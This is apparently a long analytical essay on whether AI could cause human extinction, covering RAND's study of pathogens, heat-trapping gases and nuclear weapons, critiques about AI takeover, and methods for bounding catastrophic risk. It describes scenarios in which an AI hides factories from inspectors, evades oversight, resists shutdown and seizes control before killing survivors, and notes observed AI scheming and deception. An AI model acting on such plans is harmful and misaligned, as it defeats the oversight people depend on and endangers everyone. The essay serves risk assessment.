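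An engineered disease might be worse, so the team asked how much worse it would need to be to cause extinction. Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. With 8.2 billion people alive, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000, hundreds of times more than that minimum. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill about 99.99996%, or all but one person in every 2.7 million. In a city the size of London, about 900 people would survive the first pathogen and about three would survive the second.

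These figures assume that the survivors could find each other. Three thousand people scattered across the world in ones and twos would not form a breeding population, so the species might die out at a somewhat lower lethality than 99.99996%. But survivors may well be clustered, because resistance to a disease can run in families and a remote community may escape infection.

Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 8 million people alive if one person in a thousand escaped infection. To leave only 3,000 survivors, its spread would have to be as close to total as its lethality. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbour to infected ships, and the territory recorded no deaths from influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship in and lost about a fifth of its people. Isolation has to begin before the infection arrives, so it would protect fewer communities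 from a disease that nobody had noticed.

Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly 100% of people, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. "Nearly 100%" is a loose standard, since killing 99.99% of people would meet it and still leave enough survivors to fill a large city. The team saw the main obstacle to extinction as communities that would cut themselves off, whose members an AI would have to find and kill after the pandemic.

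If a pandemic killed most people, too few would be left to operate the power stations and data centres, and according to the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI without robots to do this work would therefore probably disable itself before it could kill the survivors. This is a strong argument about present technology, but it would no longer hold once robots could run a power station and the mines and factories that supply it with parts.

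The team could not determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out. Other specialists disagree widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two researchers who consider extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at 1 in 30 this century. Part of the gap arises because Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction.

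### Heat-trapping gases

Ordinary climate change didn't meet the team's test for an extinction threat. Vermeer expects that people would move to places that were still habitable, at the poles if necessary. Ord reaches a similar conclusion about the direct risk of extinction, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, but other researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one model, clouds that cool the Earth break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times the present level, adding another 8°C of warming. The modellers regard this result as very uncertain.

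When the first version of the scenario failed, Vermeer's team looked for a stronger one, as an assessor should. They considered an AI that deliberately heated the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Industry can make such gases at scale, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that a few hundred megatons would leave nowhere on Earth where people could live. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, and around 1% of the mass of carbon dioxide emitted each year by burning fossil fuels.

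Being spread across the planet doesn't protect people if the whole planet becomes too hot. The gases therefore differ from warheads and diseases, which have to reach people one place at a time. If the team's calculation is right, the gases could kill everyone, which contradicts the intuition behind the RAND hypothesis, that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for any tool to kill them all.

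The comparison with plastic shows that the quantity is plausible for the chemical industry as a whole, but not that anyone could make that much of these particular gases in secret. Producing 300 megatons in ten years would mean making 30 million tonnes a year. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas, and within a year they had traced a large part of it to eastern China. Even if the AI stockpiled the gases before releasing them, as in the scenario The Sociable describes, a leak of 0.1% of a year's production would be 30,000 tonnes, more than twice the annual emissions reported in 2018. The factories would also need raw materials, electricity and workers, which inspectors can look for on the ground.

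The end of the scenario has another gap. When the team assessed pathogens, they asked whether a few thousand people would be left, and the same question applies here. Saying that no natural environment would be habitable doesn't quite answer it, because the oceans warm slowly and people would have decades to build cooled, sealed shelters. A conclusive case for extinction would require answering the hard engineering question of whether a few thousand people could grow food and repair their machines there for centuries.

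The team counted this scenario as a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, even though they found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

### What the AI would have to be able to do

Working through the three cases gave the team their reasons for the four requirements on their list.

| Requirement | What it involves | Why the team thought it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Aiming at the death of everyone, and not merely at some goal that harms people | None of the three scenarios could go that far by accident |
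| Control of key physical systems | Access to launch systems, robots or chemical plants | Somebody or something has to create the threat in the physical world |
| Persuasion and concealment | Getting people to help, and hiding the plan from everyone who might stop it | People who found out in time would intervene |
| Survival without human support | Keeping power and computers running after society collapses | The AI would have to go on acting until the last survivors were dead |

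Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that companies are already trying to make AI more autonomous and that developers have observed systems capable of scheming and deception.

The fourth requirement, survival without human support, doesn't seem to apply to every scenario. For the geoengineering case, The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities: organising chemical production on a large scale, hiding it, and having extinction as the objective. Once the gases were in the air, they would go on heating the planet whether or not the AI was still running. Follow-up actions would matter only if some people survived in shelters. So an AI might be an extinction threat with three of the four requirements, and an overseer would be wrong to rely on the lack of the fourth.

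People also dispute the first requirement. The RAND report says that extinction would not be plausible in these scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". The actor could be a person using an AI, which is one of the pathways that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Their other pathways include organisational failure and companies deploying systems too quickly because of competition, neither of which requires anyone to intend deaths. For geoengineering, the RAND team requires intent because making so much gas would involve hiding the work from human observers, which nobody could do by accident. That's convincing as long as the observers can act on what they see. But ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that has already got round human oversight and kills everyone as a side effect of altering the Earth's environment. Nobody could stop that AI, so it would not need to hide its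 work.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Much of this overlaps with the RAND requirements, though they don't include long-term planning, even though any of the three scenarios would require a lot of it. Axios does not list intent to kill, since an AI could escape control without wanting to harm anyone.

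### Whether the study refuted its hypothesis

The answer depends on which of the claim's four strengths an assessor is testing. The weakest requires only that some named physical process could kill everyone. By that standard, the gases probably refute the claim, subject to the doubt about shelters, while warheads don't and pathogens remain undecided. But this result doesn't involve AI. The Sociable reports that the team's "potential falsification" concerned geoengineering without AI, and the gases would be equally deadly if people released them. A reader could reasonably say that the team found an extinction threat but didn't show that AI is one.

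To refute the hypothesis at the next strength, the team would have had to show that an AI with a stated list of capabilities could carry out the whole process. They didn't claim to have shown this, and they were unsure what the AI would contribute. Supposing that an AI meets all their requirements, and so secretly controls the chemical plants, releases the gas and overheats the planet, doesn't complete the argument, because Vermeer's concealment requirement is that the AI can hide its actions "long enough for it to succeed". An AI that can do that will succeed by definition. The argument would be informative only if someone described the ability without mentioning the result, for instance as running 50 large factories for ten years without any government learning what they make. An expert in chemical inspections could then say whether any AI could do it.

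The team did not say when an AI might meet their requirements or how likely it would then be to kill everyone, so their study does not affect the two strongest versions of the claim.

Vermeer tells general readers that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". That fairly summarizes the obstacles an AI would face, but it makes the physical findings sound more comforting than they are. Before the study, he thought no tool could kill everyone, but he found one that apparently could and another that he couldn't rule out.

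### Attacks in combination

The team examined each pathway separately, but they acknowledge that a capable attacker "might choose to employ multiple methods together". They suggest that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck any centres where survivors remained. Limits on what each method could do alone don't establish a limit on what they could do together. In particular, the finding that nuclear warheads can't kill 8 billion people doesn't rule out their killing the last few thousand survivors of a pandemic.

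Even after a pandemic, people would be too spread out for nuclear weapons to kill everyone. If a disease killed 99% of people, 82 million would be left. Some would be in cities, but others would be scattered over every inhabited region, and 12,000 warheads could not reach them all. More people would also survive both attacks if the same conditions protected them from each than if the two risks were independent. For example, an island far from any target, with few visitors and its own food, is a good place to survive both a nuclear war and a pandemic.

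The report also warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. Suppose a single surviving community has a 1 in 200 chance of dying out in any year. Its chance of lasting 500 years is then about 8%. With twenty such communities facing independent risks, the chance that at least one lasts is about 80%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few thousand people in one valley would be much less safe than the same number spread across twenty places. If a drought kills the last community three centuries after an AI's attack, an assessor testing the hypothesis must decide whether the AI caused the extinction.

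ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that combinations of threats deserve more attention. Several of the great extinctions in the fossil record probably came from stresses that reinforced each other, and he thinks pathogens might more plausibly contribute to human extinction alongside other causes than alone. But he thinks it would be very hard even for several threats together to cause total extinction.

### The objection from control

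The Existential Risk Observatory published a critical response to the study in 2025. It first objects that the study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three pathways examined: nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. The Observatory says that choosing these pathways in effect meant trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than the researchers.

The second complaint is that the team asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control of the world in a similar way, perhaps helped by propaganda or by hiring people with stolen money, could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

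The example leaves out the Dutch soldiers, who had been fighting for four days when the bombs fell and lost more than 2,000 men. But including these deaths would only bring the figure to about one in 2,700. The occupation that followed supports the Observatory more strongly. The Germans murdered about 102,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, which they could not have done without first controlling the country.

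But the Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to live. People would have no reason to stop fighting an enemy they knew wanted everyone dead, so an AI with that aim would have to hide it until resistance was hopeless. The Germans also never controlled the whole world, and armies from outside drove them out. An AI would have to take control everywhere, or at least prevent anyone beyond its reach from interfering.

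If an AI had already overcome human resistance, most of the obstacles the RAND team identified would disappear. It would not need to hide its factories, and it could spend centuries looking for isolated communities. The team's calculations are mostly about an AI that has to act while people can still resist it, so they provide little reassurance about what would happen after people had lost. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report that Vermeer co-authored, describes an exercise that starts nearer to that point. In four sessions, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise was about how the government should react, so it doesn't show how likely people would be to lose control or to die afterwards.

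The Observatory's argument also has a gap. It says that extinction could follow a loss of control "if desired", and that an AI in control of the world could easily cause it. Whether extinction happened would then depend almost entirely on what the AI wanted. Yet the RAND team set motive aside, and the Observatory praises them for concentrating on what AI can do instead of what it will want. The Observatory also admits that calculation could do little to prove or disprove its scenario. It is therefore hard to accept its charge that the RAND conclusion is "vastly overconfident" without asking whether the same is true of its own argument.

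A commenter, JanJoar, granted that nobody can reason as a superhuman mind would, but replied that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools for killing everyone. The critics should therefore start by naming a strategy that the study had missed. JanJoar also thought that the Observatory was unfairly shifting the question from extinction to control, and that control wouldn't make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. But JanJoar didn't entirely side with RAND, and suspected that the team had underestimated how advanced the necessary drones already were.

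JanJoar was told that whoever controls a population can do whatever it likes with it, as past genocides carried out with simple weapons show, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry. This reply describes concretely how killing could proceed after a takeover, but it gives no concrete account of the takeover itself, which is what sceptics doubt.

Asking critics for a named strategy is reasonable when they claim that one exists, but less reasonable as a test of whether the list of pathways is complete. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. In 1930 an assessor could have read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells, but physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fission, so nobody could have calculated what such a bomb would do. A study of the deadliest known weapons would therefore have missed the most important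 weapon of the next twenty years.

Critics also have a good reason not to answer in public, since it would be reckless to post a feasible way to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, deliberately leave usable procedures out of their analysis. But critics who have worked out nothing can give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the difference. A critic with a specific pathway could show it in confidence to a panel that both sides trust, and the panel could publish its verdict without the details.

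### What a failed search is worth

If a team searches for a feasible pathway to extinction and finds none, the amount by which this should lower an assessor's estimate that one exists depends on how likely the search was to find it. Suppose an assessor cannot tell 100 worlds apart, and a feasible pathway exists in 50 of them. A search with a 30% chance of finding an existing pathway would find one in 15 of those 50 worlds and miss it in 35. It would also find nothing in the 50 worlds without a pathway. A pathway therefore exists in 35 of the 85 worlds where the search finds nothing, or about 41%, so the assessor's estimate should fall only from 50% to 41%. If the search has a 90% chance of finding an existing pathway, it misses one in just 5 worlds, and the estimate should fall to 5 in 55, or about 9%.

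In general, if p is the probability that a pathway exists before the search and s is the chance that the search would find it, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

The starting estimate matters as well as the quality of the search.

| Chance of finding a pathway that exists | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
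| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

Someone who starts out 90% confident that a pathway exists should still put the chance at nearly 50% after an excellent search finds none. Two people can therefore accept the same negative study as sound and still reasonably disagree about this.

The formula assumes that the search either finds a pathway or doesn't, but the RAND results were less clear-cut. Only in the nuclear case did the search find almost nothing. A "potential falsification" should raise an assessor's estimate if teams are more likely to report one when a real pathway exists. For example, if they would report one 40% of the time when there is a pathway and 20% when there isn't, an estimate of 50% should rise to 67%. The finding closest to the wording of the hypothesis was against it, so it is odd to treat the study as reassuring on balance.

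Astronomers can tell roughly how complete their search for dangerous asteroids is. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and that the estimated chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. They can estimate the proportion still missing partly from how often their telescopes pick up asteroids already in the catalogue, because few can be left to find if nearly all those in a new survey are already known.

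Nobody has a comparable figure for the RAND search. The search would find a real pathway only if the team had listed it and then recognised it as real. If each of these steps had a 50% chance of success, the search would have a 25% chance. But nobody knows how many pathways exist, so nobody knows what share of them the three scenarios cover. There are also no scenarios with known answers on which to test the team's judgement.

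An assessor could try to imitate the astronomers by having two teams list pathways separately and then compare. Suppose one team listed ten and the other twelve, with six in common. The second team would have found six of the first team's ten, which suggests that it found about 60% of all pathways, so the total would be around twenty. The two lists together contain sixteen pathways, so about four would be missing from both. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many errors their reviewers have overlooked. But it works only if the teams search independently, and people who study extinction read the same books. The RAND team started from threats that were already widely discussed. A second team that did the same would produce a very similar list, and the overlap would make both searches look more complete than they were.

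The quality of the search also varies between findings. The team calculated some limits, such as the land that 12,000 warheads could cover, and those results hold for any attacker using those weapons, however intelligent. Other findings report only that the team couldn't see how an AI would do something, so they depend on what three people could think of. One example is the uncertainty about AI's role in geoengineering, where a superintelligence might see a way that they didn't. More people could improve this part of the search, particularly people who expect the hypothesis to be false and who draw up their own list before seeing RAND's.

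## Putting a probability on an event without precedent

The RAND study put no probability on extinction, but Hubinger and many other researchers and forecasters have. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. For human extinction the count is zero, which is some evidence about the overall risk but very little about the risk from AI.

### What survival can show

Suppose the chance of extinction is p every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of surviving n years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A statistician who wants 95% confidence rejects any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value she can't reject satisfies

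(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large this is close to the 3/n used earlier for Russell's margin, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

General-purpose chatbots have been widely available since late 2022, so n is about four. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53% a year. At this standard, four years of survival can't rule out an even chance that AI kills everyone each year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but their reasons must come from something other than the record. The calculation also assumes that every year repeats the same trial. The models of 2026 can do much more than those of 2022, so we can't learn much about their risk from having survived the earlier ones.

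The same method works much better for natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A species would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long at the higher rate, and about a 10% chance at the lower one. These bounds cover asteroids and volcanoes because our ancestors lived with both, but they don't cover AI, which is new.

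Another difficulty is observer selection. If AI had killed everyone in 2024, nobody would now be counting years of survival, so anyone who counts them will find an unbroken run. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from the historical record therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers.

Their claim is contested. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, of which 500 are safe and 500 have a 90% chance of losing all their inhabitants. Survivors on both kinds of planet see the same record of survival, but only about 50 of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants, compared with all 500 safe ones. If one of them reasons as though she were a random survivor, she should put the chance that her planet is dangerous at 50 in 550, or about 9%, down from 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who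 knows of only one inhabited planet may reason like this. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the supposed bias doesn't exist, and a forum post, *against anthropic shadow*, argues the same more tentatively. The dispute matters little for AI, because the bound is 53% a year even if there is no bias, and if there is one, the record is even weaker evidence of safety.

### Two colliders

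Particle physicists have had to assess a disaster that nobody could safely test for. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways this could happen in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn the nuclei it touched into more of itself.

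The reviewers focused mostly on strangelets, which would be dangerous only if four conditions held. Strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The lumps would also need a negative charge, so that they attracted nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers argued mainly from theory, which counted against all four conditions.

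The reviewers also had evidence from the Moon, which cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been hitting for billions of years. They estimated that it has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei at energies that earlier accelerators had reached.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this cosmic-ray argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it creates flies off at nearly the speed of light and will probably break up. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would later explode. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars, only a few per galaxy in a thousand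 years, to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that even that bound has a loophole, because a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it reached a star. They thought this far-fetched, and said that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

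Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found the bounds far less reassuring than the people who calculated them did. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he multiplies 2 in 100 million by the world's population, then 6 billion, and gets 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The weakest of the Brookhaven reviewers' bounds, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of their review had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but as far as he knew, the laboratory never sought new approval based on the revised case.

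Kent added that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero. To work out how low such a limit should be, he started from British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept more than a one in a million annual chance of killing about five people. He calculated that a government equally strict about killing everyone would have to keep the annual risk below about 1 in 10^15. Russell's suggested limit for AI, 1 in 100 million, is ten million times higher.

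Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which had by then been running for five years, had ignored observer selection. The Earth's survival can't show that such disasters are rare, because nobody could have observed anything else. The survival of other planets is better evidence, since people would still be here to notice if Jupiter had become a black hole. But nobody could see a collapse of empty space coming, because it would travel at the speed of light.

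For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. They assumed the collider's risk was at most a thousandth of the natural risk, and so put it below 1 in a trillion a year.

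Kent disputed the correction too, arguing in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that if a danger strikes planets at a constant rate, and only after they have formed, their dates of formation are no evidence of that rate. This objection is weaker against a collapse of empty space, the danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument, because such a collapse would destroy a region before any planet could form there. But Kent also pointed out that, on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, the collider's risk could be as much as a tenth of the natural risk.

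The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, changed even more. The law professor Eric Johnson tells its history in *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009). In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers had called an accelerator that could make dangerous black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, physicists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. In its 2003 safety study, CERN answered that the black holes would evaporate at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, whose own work had supported Hawking's prediction, wrote with a co-author that it was "an open question" whether real black holes do this.

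CERN then commissioned another review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had struck the Earth, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. For black holes they relied on a more detailed argument by Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, which has several layers:

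- Black holes this small should evaporate almost instantly.
- If they don't, most should carry an electric charge. Charged ones from cosmic-ray collisions would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are both still here.
- If they are somehow both stable and neutral, they might pass straight through the Earth, so its survival proves little. But in some versions of the theory they would grow too slowly to do any harm before the Sun dies.
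- In the other versions, they would have destroyed white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to trap them. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that have survived for a billion years or more.

Johnson says the last layer of the argument depends on eight particular white dwarfs. He also shows that the conclusion became more certain as it passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee called the result "proof". Ellis's review had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. This doesn't mean the LHC was dangerous, and the 2008 argument was much better than the one it replaced, but physicists had been just as confident in the earlier arguments. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter either, because on Giddings and Mangano's most pessimistic figures a trapped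 black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

Nobody can yet make an argument of this quality about AI. Particles have collided in nature for billions of years, but as far as anyone can tell, a superintelligence has never arisen naturally. Physicists have well-tested theories of how matter behaves at a given energy, while nobody has a theory that predicts what goals a more capable model will have or what it will do. Unlike the LHC's protons, AI models also change from year to year and may behave differently when they are observed. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that become possible only with a new technology.

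### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that he had overlooked something must be vastly greater than that. Kent had argued more generally in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that scientists often dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being right in everyday research, but that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

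Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument in a safety report is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. The calculation is

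P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001)

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original estimate even smaller would hardly change the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Experts can also calculate correctly from a bad model. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The RHIC strangelet bound took around 30 steps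 to derive. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk it was meant to exclude.

The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument for safety may still have a true conclusion, just as a mistake in an engineer's report on a bridge doesn't usually mean that the bridge will fall. The best remedy is to add arguments that don't share the same weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers work partly this way. But Kent warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC weren't fully independent, because a mistake about the physics could undermine both.

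Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and everyone should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

No one has a serious one-in-a-billion estimate for AI extinction risk. Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong still matters a great deal for estimates near 0% or 100%, though less for moderate ones. If a sceptic is 90% sure of her argument that AI could never kill everyone, and would put the risk at 5% if the argument were unsound, her estimate should be 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, rather than zero. If someone else is 70% sure of an argument that implies a 99% chance of extinction, and would otherwise say 5%, his estimate should be about 71%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who states a probability close to 0% or 100% needs to be about as sure that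 the reasoning behind it contains no mistake.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Correcting an estimate for argument error requires more estimates, which are also guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think that every published probability of extinction from AI is such a guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters cannot convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement.

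To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of similar events. An insurer might use drivers of the same age in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps predict whether developers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is what forecasters most need to know.

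A good theory can replace past cases as the basis for estimating a probability. No one has seen a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. The nearest equivalent for AI is models that compare the computing power of machines and the human brain. These rest on much shakier assumptions, and even if they were right about when powerful AI will arrive, they wouldn't show whether people could control it.

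That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People trust some forecasters because of their records, but a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is just as far from anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster could badly overestimate rare risks without damaging her record. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic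 score, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), it would take about a trillion.

The example shows that ordinary records are almost no guide to skill with rare events, but it exaggerates how hard differences in that skill are to detect. F and G agree on 99% of their forecasts, and because they predict different events, luck outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under either rule. A tournament could ask that many about unusual weather or bank failures. The harder problem is that its organizers would still have to assume that skill with those questions carries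 over to extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the upper end of her range. This scoring objection is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, which is close to the top of her range but is also the average of what she believes. Selection is a better objection, though distrusting high estimates is not a reason to think the risk is low.

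### What experts and forecasters have said

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
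|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and those who succeeded were paid, but the organisers reported that "Few minds were changed". In a follow-up study, the organisers traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what others would say. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this could make later tournaments less informative, because participants can now aim for the published medians.

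The organisers have checked some of the shorter-range forecasts, and in 2025 they reported that both groups had underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and AI experts about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so that July. The experts came closer here, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, so the check gives little reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. It does suggest that both groups expected powerful AI too late. Expecting it sooner would raise their estimates for this century if they changed nothing else, but much of their disagreement was about what would happen once such AI existed.

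In a larger survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is a broader outcome than extinction. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A different group answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the narrower question should have had the lower median. Many respondents apparently had no settled probability in mind, and naming a cause seems to have raised their estimates, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

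### Why 241 models are not 241 witnesses

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the broader of those two questions. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers.

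The models' agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had investigated separately, because developers train their models on much the same text, including the published surveys. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' later training.

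A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. With a correlation of 0.9, it is barely more than one. Nobody has measured the correlation, because nobody knows the true answer, but adding another hundred models would make almost no difference in either case.

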